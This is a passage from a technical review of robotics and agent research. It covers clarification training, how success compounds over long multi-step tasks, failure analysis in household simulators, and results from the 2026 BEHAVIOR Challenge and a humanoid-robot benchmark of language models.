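Here "goal" is a written description of what the user really wants, and L is its length in tokens. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier stays silent. The simulated user reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the clarifier can't earn rewards with vague requests for more detail.

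Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only about 0.3 steps per task. Although it was trained on retail tasks, it helped more with airline bookings (24.5% to 29.9%) than with retail (22.8% to 24.2%). There were only 50 airline tasks, so the airline gain amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent. An untrained model more than four times the clarifier's size asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered average success, to 23.0%.

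Clarification could improve success only slightly in this setting. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without the clarifier and 17.8% with it. When Deng and colleagues told the same agent everything the user wanted from the start, it succeeded on 18%. The clarifier thus provided almost all of the available benefit, but the agent still failed more than four in five tasks for other reasons. In a test with different limits on the number of questions, success rose at first as the limit increased, then leveled off or fell.

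Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward usefulness instead. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers may yield information, but it can't affect the choice. Asking when the user has to arrive can. They define the value of a question as

g = expected score if the agent asks − expected score if it carries on

Running the same conversation with and without the extra question, with the same hidden user goal, and comparing the results gives an estimate of g. The agent may still ask its own questions when it carries on, so g measures only what the extra question adds. This resembles the value of information from the previous section, except that it depends on the agent's actual abilities, so even a perfect question has a value of zero if the agent ignores the answer.

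CLEAT trains the agent together with a small network that predicts g, because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. In use, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

On IN3, a set of clear and under-specified requests, CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the under-specified ones. It judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, up from 65.7% before training. Its accuracy on clear requests must have been below this overall figure, so it asked needlessly about at least 16% of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task results raised overall accuracy only to 66.1%, which supports the view that rewarding outcomes alone does not teach an agent when to ask.

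Deciding to ask was easier than asking the right questions. CLEAT asked about most under-specified requests but recovered only 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another benchmark, where questions lacked information needed to answer them, it obtained all the missing information in only 34.9% of cases.

One travel task illustrates the last part of the skill, which is using the answer. The user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this preference into a malformed search, while the trained agent chose an itinerary that satisfied it. Across all travel tasks, the average score rose from 26.7% to 63.7%.

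Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain instead of value to choose which questions to practice. Scores were lower in all six settings they tested. On airline tasks, the score fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% the agent reached with no such guidance. Some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern favors rewarding questions for their effect on the task.

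A robot can often find missing information itself instead of asking the user. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes between doubts caused by an incomplete view and doubts about what the user means. If the robot can see only the back of a mug, it should walk around the table before it asks about the picture on the front. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) builds the choice between looking and asking into a training environment. The agent has tools for moving, looking, handling objects and asking, but it receives no list of the objects in the home.

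### Simulated users and real people

The main objection to most of these results is that the users were simulated. In Ask-to-Act, the user knows which cup is right, answers immediately and never makes a mistake. Real users misunderstand questions, forget where they left things and sometimes don't reply. Suppose a robot needs three yes-or-no answers to identify a cup, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it trusts every answer, it has only a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting all the information right.

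Some questions are also harder to answer than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that choosing questions only for their expected information can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and so to more questions. Their robot also takes into account how easily a person can answer. For instance, it might ask about an object's color even if asking about its exact shape would in theory rule out more candidates.

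*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users behave differently from people. They asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for human users, and used polite expressions about twice as often. These differences make simulated users a doubtful substitute for people, though they don't show that the simulated users' answers were more accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that automatic scoring of whether an agent completed a task can differ from the user's own judgment.

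More varied simulations can address part of the objection. *PACT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a household robot's policy for asking questions, then tests it over several simulated days with ten simulated people, each with their own traits and routines. Some tests pair the robot with a different person or home. This better tests whether the robot can adapt to someone new, although the people are still simulated.

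A robot trained with a simulated user could also learn that user's habits and then fail with a real person. Similarly, the models in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* relied on cues in the text instead of visual input.

Studies with real people are few and small. People answering Ask-to-Clarify's questions had simple choices to make, so there was little room for misunderstanding. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) had 18 people work with a real robot on three tasks of five to eight steps each. The robot asked them for physical help with steps it was likely to fail, which is different from asking what a command means. People accepted 55% of its requests when it relied on a language model alone, and 86% when the system also estimated what the robot could do and how much work it was asking of the person. A test with simulated users who always cooperate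 would not have shown this difference.

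## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent that knows exactly what the user wants can still fail a long task, because errors accumulate in carrying out steps as well as in choosing them. If a task has n subtasks and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole task is

P(whole task) = pⁿ

By this formula, a controller that succeeds at each subtask 80% of the time completes two in a row 64% of the time, seven 21% of the time and fifteen only 3.5% of the time. To complete fifteen in half of its attempts, it would have to succeed at each one more than 95% of the time.

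Retries help a great deal if they are independent too. An agent that notices a failure and tries once more fails only if both attempts fail, so its success rate per subtask rises to

1 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96

Its chance of completing seven subtasks is then 0.75, and its chance of completing fifteen is 0.54.

Because real failures are not independent, the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose a robot succeeds at every subtask in four kitchens out of five and at none in the fifth, where the light is too dim for its camera. It succeeds at 80% of single subtasks and also at 80% of fifteen-subtask tasks, so the formula is much too pessimistic, although retrying in the dim kitchen is useless. The formula is too optimistic when one subtask makes the next one harder, for instance when the robot puts down a pan where it will later block the arm.

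### How one subtask makes the next one harder

A subtask can make the next one harder even when it succeeds. In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO and changed one thing in each scene that should not have mattered. For example, a robot that had learned to move an empty bowl had to move one with a potato in it, as if the previous subtask had been to put the potato there. Across four policies, success fell on 50% to 68% of the skills, and where it fell, the average relative drop was between 34% and 67%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because some success rates would have fallen by chance and the averages leave out the skills that did not get worse.

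Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by testing four policies, all now old, on ten chains of three skills. They moved the arm back to a neutral position after each skill, so an awkward arm position could not explain the failures. Even so, the policies mostly completed far fewer chains than the product of their success rates on the separate skills would predict. Training on nearly 30 times as many demonstrations, with more varied scenes, helped one policy slightly, made no difference to another and made two worse.

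*LADDER* (2026) tests newer systems on tasks that differ mainly in length. Its 145 simulated tasks have between one and ten subgoals, each of which is to move one object to one place. Most of the longer tasks add subgoals to a shorter task in the same scene. The table shows success rates for three systems, with pⁿ in brackets, where p is the system's success rate on single subgoals and n is the number of subgoals in the task.

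| System | 1 subgoal | 2 subgoals | 5 subgoals | 10 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA given the whole command | 85% | 27% (73%) | 0% (45%) | 1% (21%) |
| The same VLA given one subgoal at a time, with checks | 80% | 58% (64%) | 8% (33%) | 3% (11%) |
| GPT-Policy, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 86% (80%) | 52% (58%) | 39% (33%) |

The VLA that received the whole command did much worse than pⁿ as soon as there were two subgoals. It had learned mostly from recordings of single movements, so "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" was an unfamiliar kind of command. On a real robot arm, success similarly fell from 67% with one subgoal to 1% with two or three.

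Giving the VLA one subgoal at a time brought its success rate close to pⁿ for two subgoals, but not for five or ten. GPT-Policy stayed near pⁿ throughout. It has no learned controller. Instead, the language model calls simple tools, such as one that moves the gripper to a point, and looks at the scene after each call, so it can often repair a mistake before going on. This costs about $4 an attempt, and in the simulator GPT-Policy also had exact depth measurements. The comparison with pⁿ is only approximate because the longest tasks include more of the hardest kind, in which objects must be returned to their earlier positions.

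### Where 81 attempts went wrong

A success rate below pⁿ shows that something besides the skills is failing, but it doesn't identify the cause. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by examining failed attempts one by one. They tested a planner-and-skills agent in RoboCasa365, a large household simulator, on all 20 of its composite tasks that require the robot to move between work areas. The tasks have 2 to 15 subtasks, with an average of 4.55. The planner, a language model called Kimi K3, sends short instructions to a VLA, which both drives the robot's base and moves its arm. After each instruction, the planner checks the scene and decides whether to repeat the subtask or move on.

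The VLA succeeded on 80% of single tasks, but the full system completed only 19% of the composite ones. If every subtask succeeded independently 80% of the time, the average over the 20 tasks would be 41%. The system did worse than this on short and long tasks alike:

| Tasks | Expected from 0.8ⁿ | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with 2 to 4 subtasks | 49.6% | 23.1% |
| 7 tasks with 5 to 15 subtasks | 25.0% | 11.4% |
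| All 20 | 41.0% | 19.0% |

The true shortfall is larger, because the formula assumes no retries and the planner could retry failed subtasks. With one independent retry for every subtask, the expected average would be about 84%. Evidently a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. The subtasks in these chores may also be harder than the single tasks behind the 80% figure, which would explain part of the gap.

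The system made five attempts at each task and failed 81 of the 100. Wang, Li and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered:

1. They compared what each subtask should have achieved with what the simulator recorded, and marked every mismatch as a possible cause.
2. They checked whether the robot put the error right within its next three decisions. If it did, they discarded that error. They also discarded errors that the robot corrected later.
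3. Among the errors that remained and prevented the robot from finishing, they chose the earliest.

Suppose a robot fails to grasp a cup, then drives to the table and tries to place it anyway. The failure counts as a grasping error, because the failed grasp caused the bad placement. If the robot goes back, picks up the cup and then drops it beside the tray, the failure counts as a placement error. If it stops too far from the counter and never moves closer, all the failed grasps that follow count as a base-position error.

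A language model suggested the causes and people checked them. On a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers independently chose the same broad category in 26 cases. The overall results were:

| Cause | Failed attempts | Share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17 | 21.0% | Choosing the wrong container, or doing subtasks in the wrong order |
| Navigation and base position | 21 | 25.9% | Reaching the right counter but stopping where the arm cannot work |
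| Local manipulation | 43 | 53.1% | Missing a grasp, dropping an object or putting it in the wrong spot |

These shares do not measure how hard each stage is, because an early error can hide a later one. A robot that goes to the wrong cupboard never attempts the grasp, which it might also have failed. Fixing every planning error would therefore make fewer than 17 more attempts succeed.

Many evaluations use a simpler method and record the first subgoal the robot did not reach. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automate this in *RoboCasa-Shift*, but point out that it does not identify when the failure began. In the example of the robot parked too far away, the first missing subgoal would be the grasp, although the mistake was in the parking. Their study also shows how few long tasks are suitable for studying such failures. They wanted tasks that the VLA GR00T N1.5 could complete at least 12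 times in 20 under normal conditions, and only 4 of 16 candidates qualified.

### Four remedies

Wang, Li and colleagues then added four remedies, each aimed at errors they had found, without retraining the VLA.

- **Guidance from demonstrations.** For each task, a language model finds a matching demonstration in the training data and summarizes it on a card. The card gives the goal, the order of the subtasks, a few pictures and the signs that each subtask is complete.
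- **Visual memory.** The system stores what the robot has seen during the attempt. The planner can ask a question such as "Where was the basket last seen?" and gets back the 16 most relevant images.
- **Base adjustment.** Before the arm starts work, the system measures the distance to the target. Up to 0.75 meters, the robot stays where it is. Between 0.75 and 1 meter, it shifts its base by up to 25 centimeters. Beyond 1 meter, it plans a path to a better position.
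- **Gripper adjustment.** The system locates the target with a depth camera and moves the gripper up to 30 centimeters toward it, and then the VLA takes over again.

The table shows how success changed as the remedies were added one at a time, and when one was removed from the full system.

| Remedy | Success after adding it | Full system without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | |
| Demonstrations | 25% | 39% |
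| Visual memory | 29% | 41% |
| Base adjustment | 40% | 35% |
| Gripper adjustment | 47% | 40% |

Together the remedies turned 30 failures into successes and two successes into failures. Only base adjustment had an effect clearly beyond chance when added on its own. This crude remedy checks the distance to the target but ignores whether the arm can get there without hitting something. That it helped so much suggests the robot often had the needed skill but was trying it from a place where it could not work.

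More memory did not always improve success. The full system's success fell from 47% to 35% when the planner received 32 evenly spaced past images at every turn instead of requesting relevant ones.

By the formula, independent subtasks would each need to succeed about 64% of the time to produce the original 19%, and about 83% of the time to produce 47%. The remedies therefore raised the effective reliability of a subtask to slightly above the VLA's 80% on single tasks.

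Planning failures fell from 17 to 1 and navigation and base-position failures from 21 to 5, but manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47. They rose because twelve attempts that had failed through bad planning or positioning now got far enough to fail at manipulation, not because the VLA had become worse at handling objects. The gripper adjustment reduced missed grasps from ten to three, but many of the remaining failures involved misplaced objects, objects dropped on the way and collisions that disturbed the scene.

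The improvement also appeared in other tests. When new seeds changed the layouts and starting positions, success rose from 18% to 49%, though the 20 tasks were still the same and the system had a demonstration card for each. On five chores from BEHAVIOR-1K, the simulator used in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, success rose from 14% to 37% after the researchers retrained the VLA on that simulator's data. A real two-armed robot that had to carry a storage box to a table or serve a meal succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, up from 5.

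A stronger policy can achieve similar results without any of these additions. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a single VLA with no separate planner, completed 44% of the original attempts and 45% of those on new seeds. Other VLAs that worked alone completed between 2% and 15%. So the low scores of most VLAs on long tasks don't come from an inherent limit of the design. Diagnosing failures is still probably cheaper than training a much stronger policy.

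### When two stages look alike

A robot can have every skill it needs and still lose track of where it is in the task. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a can in a basket and then lift the basket. It put the can in on its second turn, but it went back to that finished subtask on its sixth, later turned its attention to an unrelated shoe, and never lifted the basket.

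A common reason for such lapses is that most VLAs, as mentioned earlier, process only the current moment. Suppose a robot has to open a bottle and pour from it. The image of the bottle in its gripper looks almost the same before and after it removes the cap. If two stages produce the same image, a policy without memory must treat them in the same way:

π(action | image, command) at stage 3 = π(action | image, command) at stage 7

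A robot that loses track of its progress may repeat a step, skip one, or stop too early because the scene resembles the end of the task. A short memory doesn't solve this if the step that matters happened a minute ago. In *HELM* (2026), annotators labeled 83 failed attempts by an older VLA, and the most common label was for actions that conflicted with a subgoal the robot had completed before its memory began.

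*Cortex* (2026) attributes the falling success of single VLAs on long tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, to "premature task completion due to temporal ambiguity". The evidence is mixed. One VLA, X-VLA, fell from 77% on short tasks to 66% on long ones, but π0.5 scored 83% on both and the older π0 did better on the long tasks. *Cortex* also reports no count of how many attempts ended too early. In the real-robot failures it describes, the VLAs confused similar stages in other ways. π0.5 kept repeating the same movement, and a version with a few seconds of memory tried to pour before it had opened the bottle.

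Agents do sometimes stop early, though, and *LADDER* reports how often one system did. PSP-Agent, in which a language model plans the subgoals and calls ready-made movement tools, sometimes treated an unfinished task as complete and stood still for the rest of the attempt. These early stops accounted for 4.0% to 8.5% of all subgoals, depending on the set of tasks. In the set where the agent did best, they accounted for nearly half of everything it failed to complete. Some of these mistakes are understandable, because a camera often cannot show whether an object is inside a deep bin.

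*Cortex* addresses this by pairing a VLA with a planner that keeps a written record of what the robot has done, such as "I pressed the left button twice and the middle button six times". The planner reads this record along with the camera images, names the current subtask and updates the record when the subtask is complete. Its training focuses on the roughly one-second transitions between subtasks, which make up only a small part of an ordinary recording. It also learns to signal when the whole task is finished. Training with more of these transitions raised the planner's score for naming the right subtask on held-out recordings from 3.40 to 3.85 out of 5, even with fewer training examples in total.

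The system was then tested on two real tasks of 14 steps each, washing a beaker and stirring a chemical mixture, with 20 trials per task:

| System | Chemistry: steps completed | Chemistry: success | Washing: steps completed | Washing: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, given the whole task | 2.5 | 0% | 3.7 | 0% |
| VLA with a few seconds of memory, given the whole task | 4.1 | 0% | 6.5 | 0% |
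| Cortex | 11.0 | 65% | 10.5 | 55% |
| A person chooses the subtasks | 12.2 | 75% | 11.6 | 70% |

The last two rows use the same controller, a VLA with a few seconds of memory, trained on recordings cut into subtasks. A success rate of 75% over 14 steps corresponds to about 98% per step, including any retries, so the skills themselves were good. The VLAs in the first two rows lacked a reliable way to determine which step came next.

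Keeping count remains difficult even with a written record. In one simulated task, the robot must press one button twice, another seven times and a third once, and the scene looks the same after each press. Cortex succeeded in 20% of attempts, and the five comparison policies never succeeded.

### Weak skills or bad handovers?

A skill is weak if it fails even when the robot starts it from a suitable position, with the right instruction, in a scene like those in its training. A handover is bad if the robot starts the wrong skill, or starts the right one at the wrong time or from an unsuitable state. Better training of single skills would fix weak skills but might do little for bad handovers.

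The RoboCasa365 results are not enough to determine how many failures come from weak skills and how many from bad handovers. If subtasks were independent and the robot never retried, skills that work 80% of the time would cause 59 failures in 100 attempts, and bad handovers would account for the other 22 of the 81 observed. If every subtask got one independent retry, weak skills would cause only about 16 failures, leaving 65 for handovers. Inspection of individual attempts found a split between these two estimates, with 43 manipulation failures and 38 failures of planning or positioning. But a failed grasp may itself result from a bad handover if an earlier subtask left the object in an awkward place or changed how the scene looks.

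Experiments with nearly perfect handovers are more informative. In *LADDER*, one version of the system gave the VLA the correct subgoals and used simulator data to determine exactly when each was complete. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts, compared with 25.0% when a vision-language model planned the subgoals and checked their completion. Better handovers could thus have added only about five points, and most of the remaining failures came from the VLA's weak skills. In the 14-step tasks, success rose by 10 and 15 points, or two and three trials out of 20, when a person chose the subtasks instead of Cortex's planner, but 25% to 30% of attempts still failed.

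Handovers mattered far more in systems that gave a VLA the whole task at once. They also mattered when software split up the command but did not check that each subgoal was complete before starting the next. In *LADDER*, such software lost between 33% and 43% of all subgoals at handovers, and a visual check reduced this to 3.4%. Splitting up the command was easier than judging progress. The best vision-language models produced the correct list of subgoals for 93% of tasks, but when shown a scene partway through a task, the best of them correctly identified which subgoals were complete only 71% of the time.

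Bad handovers therefore seem to cause most failures in systems that do not track their progress, and weak skills seem to cause most failures in systems that do. Of the 53 failures left after the four remedies, 47 were in manipulation, which fits this pattern. To separate the two causes properly, researchers could start each skill from the states that earlier subtasks leave behind, give it the correct instruction, and compare its success rate with the rate from a fresh start.

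## How much of a household chore can a robot complete?

In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the best system met 68% of the goal conditions of simulated household chores and fully completed 48% of the chores. The winner a year earlier met 26% and completed 12%. The competition is useful evidence on long tasks because its robots have to do whole chores, such as cooking hot dogs or putting dishes away.

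The chores take place in a simulator called OmniGibson. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's call for participation, OmniGibson models cloth, liquids, and changes such as heating and cutting, so a robot can fold, pour and cook as well as carry. The robot is a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro, with a base that rolls in any direction, a torso that bends, and two seven-jointed arms with simple grippers. It has one camera on its head and one on each wrist.

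The overview of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) lists 100 chores in seven scenes. For each chore, people steered the robot by remote control through 200 successful demonstrations. The recordings total 1,950 hours, or about six minutes per demonstration. The time limit for each chore was twice the average human time in 2025 and one and a half times in 2026. The organizers rank entries by q-score, the share of goal conditions met. The tests use the same chores as the demonstrations but move the objects and the robot's starting position. Teams can try ten arrangements of each chore themselves, and the organizers run the leading entries on other, hidden arrangements.

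### Codes in place of commands

The 2025 winner, a team of three called the Robot Learning Collective, did not use written commands at all. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe how they replaced the text input of π0.5 with 50 learned codes, one for each chore. Each code is a list of 2,048 numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The policy then has the form

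π(actions | images, joint positions, code of chore k), with k from 1 to 50

A code means only "do what these 200 recordings show". Nobody could ask this robot for a chore outside the list, or even for a variation such as putting the dishes away but leaving the blue cup out. The team chose this design because the challenge did not test new chores or whether a robot understands goals stated in language. The score therefore measures how well the robot carries out long chores it has trained on, and is no evidence that it would understand a request.

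*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's next system, which kept the codes and extended them to 100 chores. Each new code started as a weighted average of the codes for similar old chores. "Freeze fruit", for example, started from "freeze pies", "clearing food from table into fridge" and "storing food". The matches came from a similarity search over names, skills and objects, and people and Claude models reviewed them. The developers thus did some of the interpreting that a robot with a text input would have to do itself.

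Other entries did use text, but their scores don't cleanly measure how well they follow language either. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 runner-up, which receives both a written instruction and a code that identifies the chore. The code matters because 17 of the 100 chores start in the same kitchen, so the first image is often not enough to tell which chore it is. *RoboHarness* (2026) tested a language-model agent on ten of the chores, using prompts that a person had written for each chore and that included a procedure for doing it.

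### The 2025 results

The Collective ranked first on BEHAVIOR's hidden arrangements, with a q-score of 0.260 and 12.4% of its attempts completed. Nvidia's Comet team came second with 0.251 and 11.4%, and the third-place entry scored 0.159. The top two systems were both built on π0.5. Four of the 18 entries on the leaderboard scored zero even on the public arrangements.

Larchenko and colleagues labeled the causes of failure on 15 of the 50 chores. About a third of failures came from clumsiness in picking things up or letting go of them. The next most common causes were doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early, and behaving erratically in states unlike any in the training data. The robot also fell over while squatting, searched the same area repeatedly, and tried to reach through a table instead of going around it.

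The demonstrations contained almost no mistakes or corrections, because the simulation went back to the start of a step whenever an operator failed it. This made small errors worse, since a policy trained on the demonstrations might close its gripper without grasping anything and then have no example of what to do next. The team added a simple rule that opens the gripper if it has closed fully at a stage where it never did so in the demonstrations. This multiplied the q-score by 2.2 in a small test of 39 attempts at 13 chores.

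The robot could still earn partial credit on longer chores, so length alone did not seem to be a fundamental obstacle. The chores it never finished usually contained one very precise step, or a sequence slightly beyond what the policy could follow.

### The 2026 results

The table shows the top six entries in 2026 on the hidden arrangements, as reproduced by He and colleagues from the official leaderboard. The last column gives the average q-score of the unfinished attempts, calculated from the other two columns as (q − s) / (1 − s), where q is the q-score and s is the share of attempts finished.

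| Team | q-score | Attempts finished | Average q-score of unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% | 0.26 |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% | 0.27 |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% | 0.27 |

When the best system failed to finish a chore, it was usually far from done, leaving about 60% of the goal conditions unmet on average. Results varied widely between chores, though. In He and colleagues' own tests, their system, IF1001, scored 0.71 on sorting vegetables but finished the job in only one of 30 attempts. It picked up the trash successfully in all 30 attempts and scored zero in all 30 attempts at cleaning a trumpet.

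Huawei's team, The North Star, came fourth in 2025 with a score of 0.120. The leaderboard lists the 2026 winner's method only as hierarchical, with recursive self-improvement. IF1001 and Cyber used world action models, which predict both how the scene will look and what the robot should do. The basic network from He et al., trained on all 100 chores, scored 0.434 on the public arrangements. Adding a small trained module for each of 17 groups of chores raised the score to 0.494. Choosing the best configuration for each chore, and adding modules for picking, placing, opening and closing, raised it to 0.581.

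On the 50 chores from 2025, IF1001 scored 0.588 on the public arrangements, compared with the 2025 winner's 0.261, despite having less time. The improvement since 2025 is therefore not explained by easier chores.

Reliability is a large part of what is still missing. He and colleagues also took the best result for each arrangement from all their past evaluations, which gave a q-score of 0.891. Versions of the system had finished the chore at least once in 79.5% of these arrangements. The competition forbids teams to submit such a selection, and a household could not use one.

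Public scores can also be misleading. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a q-score of 0.641 for the Shanghai system on the public arrangements, but Anyverse, the entry based on it, scored 0.498 on the hidden ones. The report appeared after the deadline, so it may describe a better version than the one entered. Or the team may have tuned its system to the public arrangements. IF1001 scored almost the same on both sets.

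### The 2025 winner a year later

The Collective's 2026 entry came ninth, with a q-score of 0.446 on the public arrangements. The organizers ran only the top few entries on the hidden arrangements. Most of the Collective's score came from a learned policy that used a single network for all 100 chores, whereas the 2025 entry had switched among four networks for 50 chores. On the chores common to both years, the policy's q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Across all 100 chores, it scored 0.392.

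Larchenko and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their model needed more training, so they trained it for much longer. They cannot attribute the whole gain to the longer training, because they also added demonstrations of 50 more chores, improved the model and fixed bugs. The gain came even though the time limit was a quarter shorter.

On ten chores that the team reviewed in both years, the share of attempts finished rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7, counting a failure with several causes as a fraction toward each. The team traced many of the earlier ordering errors to demonstrations in which operators had kept moving the robot after the chore was done. The extra movement had taught the policy to stop too early, so in 2026 the team cut each recording at the moment of success.

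Falls also became less common, but clumsiness caused about 30 failures in both years, so it made up a larger share of failures in 2026. Manipulation failures likewise made up a larger share in RoboCasa365 after the four remedies.

The policy still depended heavily on familiar layouts. Its q-score on cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten public arrangements, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimeters below its position in every demonstration. The lower shelf probably does not fully explain the failure, since the policy also scored zero on the other three arrangements.

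The team also tried to teach recovery directly. With scripted examples of recovery, a policy for turning on a radio succeeded between 60% and 75% of the time, up from about 50%. The q-score for setting up a coffee station rose from 0.267 to 0.367 with human corrections, but the difference was not statistically significant. Producing such examples for 100 chores would have taken too long.

### Letting a language model practice

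For 14 chores, the Collective replaced the learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra worked as a code-writing agent and practiced each chore before the test. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned was stored in one long conversation and in the notes and programs it wrote.

During practice, Astra had the instruction, the formal goal conditions, the human demonstrations, and lessons from its practice on other chores. It worked on training arrangements of the chore, never on those in the test, and followed a fixed loop:

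1. It lists the hard parts of the chore, such as a grasp, a door or an insertion.
2. It saves the scene just before one of these parts, tries the part, and checks which goal conditions now hold.
3. If it keeps failing, it steps through two or three human demonstrations of the same part, compares the movements with its own, restores the saved scene and tries again.
4. Once the part works, it writes a short recipe with the exact commands and measurements.
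5. After practicing the parts, it runs the whole chore from a fresh start within the official step limit and writes a procedure for later use.

Astra controls the robot through the same three tools during practice and testing. "Observe" returns the three camera views and the robot's state. "xyz" gives the 3D position of every point in the images. "Act" sends the robot a goal, such as a gripper position or a base movement. A conventional controller then moves the robot toward the goal 30 times a second and reports whether it got there or stalled. None of the tools measures touch or force, so Astra has to infer from the images and the position of the fingers whether the robot is holding something.

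The team found that improving these tools helped more than rewording the prompts. In an early version, Astra sent short bursts of movement and could not detect the results. In another, it estimated positions from flat images and missed grasps by centimeters. Depth images reduced the position errors to about a thousandth of a millimeter, but no real depth camera is that accurate.

During practice, Astra could reset the chore, save and restore the scene, and check which goal conditions held, but it could do none of these in the test. Each test attempt started from a fresh copy of the finished practice session, so nothing carried over between attempts. During the last two days, the team checked whether the practice would transfer by moving sessions to new training arrangements, and 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded.

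Astra averaged a q-score of 0.639 on the 14 chores, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. It scored 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, where the policy scored 0.10 and IF1001 succeeded in two of 30 attempts. Its failures came mainly from imprecise placement, pouring and other fast movements. It sometimes got stuck in a loop because a chore looked finished when it was not.

The comparison favors Astra, because after practicing 27 chores the team chose 14 on which the policy was weak and either Astra had done better in trials or the policy had scored about zero. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives a better idea of how Astra would do on an average chore. In that study, Astra prepared notes from the demonstrations and then attempted all 100 chores once each. He and colleagues report that it finished 37% of them, which is close to IF1001's 41% given that a sample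 of 100 attempts has a margin of error of almost ten points.

Astra was also slow and expensive. A typical attempt took the Collective about 38 minutes, 17 times as long as the same movements would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars in fees. The learned policy cost roughly a hundredth as much, at about 30 cents per attempt ($300 for 1,000). In the study of all 100 chores, preparation and one attempt together averaged more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per chore, or about $70 by that study's rule of thumb.

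Astra's slowness is less of a problem in the simulator, which pauses while Astra computes, than it would be in a real kitchen, where the bacon would keep cooking. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allow one second of computing per simulator step, or 30 seconds per simulated second.

### Short rescues

Before letting Astra control whole chores, Larchenko and colleagues tried a cheaper arrangement in which Astra stepped in only when the learned policy was stuck. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched the three cameras at one frame per second and took notes. If the policy made no progress, for example because it kept missing the same grasp, Sol described a way to recover. Astra then took control for at most 900 actions, or 30 seconds of movement, before returning control to the policy. It could do this up to three times per attempt.

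The team could not attribute any gain to these rescues. On one chore, two monitored attempts had an average q-score of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never stepped in during one of the two. The team also gave Sol a file of comments on the policy's past failures. The system still scored zero on all eight attempts at two chores that required attaching parts (mounting a camera on a tripod and making cabinet doors).

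The problem more likely arose after Astra's rescues, when control went back to a policy that could not do the precise next step. Astra may have been capable of the rescues themselves, since in separate experiments it solved every short recovery task the team gave it, though over several turns and with a different setup. In these chores, a part that is almost attached also earns no credit.

The Shanghai system avoids this handover because its learned controller stays in charge and uses the language model's advice to change its movements. The system's q-score rose from 0.604 to 0.641 when the team added the language model, the diagnostic tools and the learned corrections. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a language model can help during a chore if the controller can use its advice.

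### A humanoid that cannot load the dishwasher

Newer language models control robots better than older ones, but they still have trouble with some everyday objects. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote and ran code, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then made ten attempts at each task in scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

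OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, the model the Collective had used, scored 46.1, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

Results varied greatly by task. In every navigation attempt, the models walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never put any laundry in the washing machine. Grasping was a common problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it. In an extra test, seven of the nine models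 broke a dish at least once despite having information that it was fragile.

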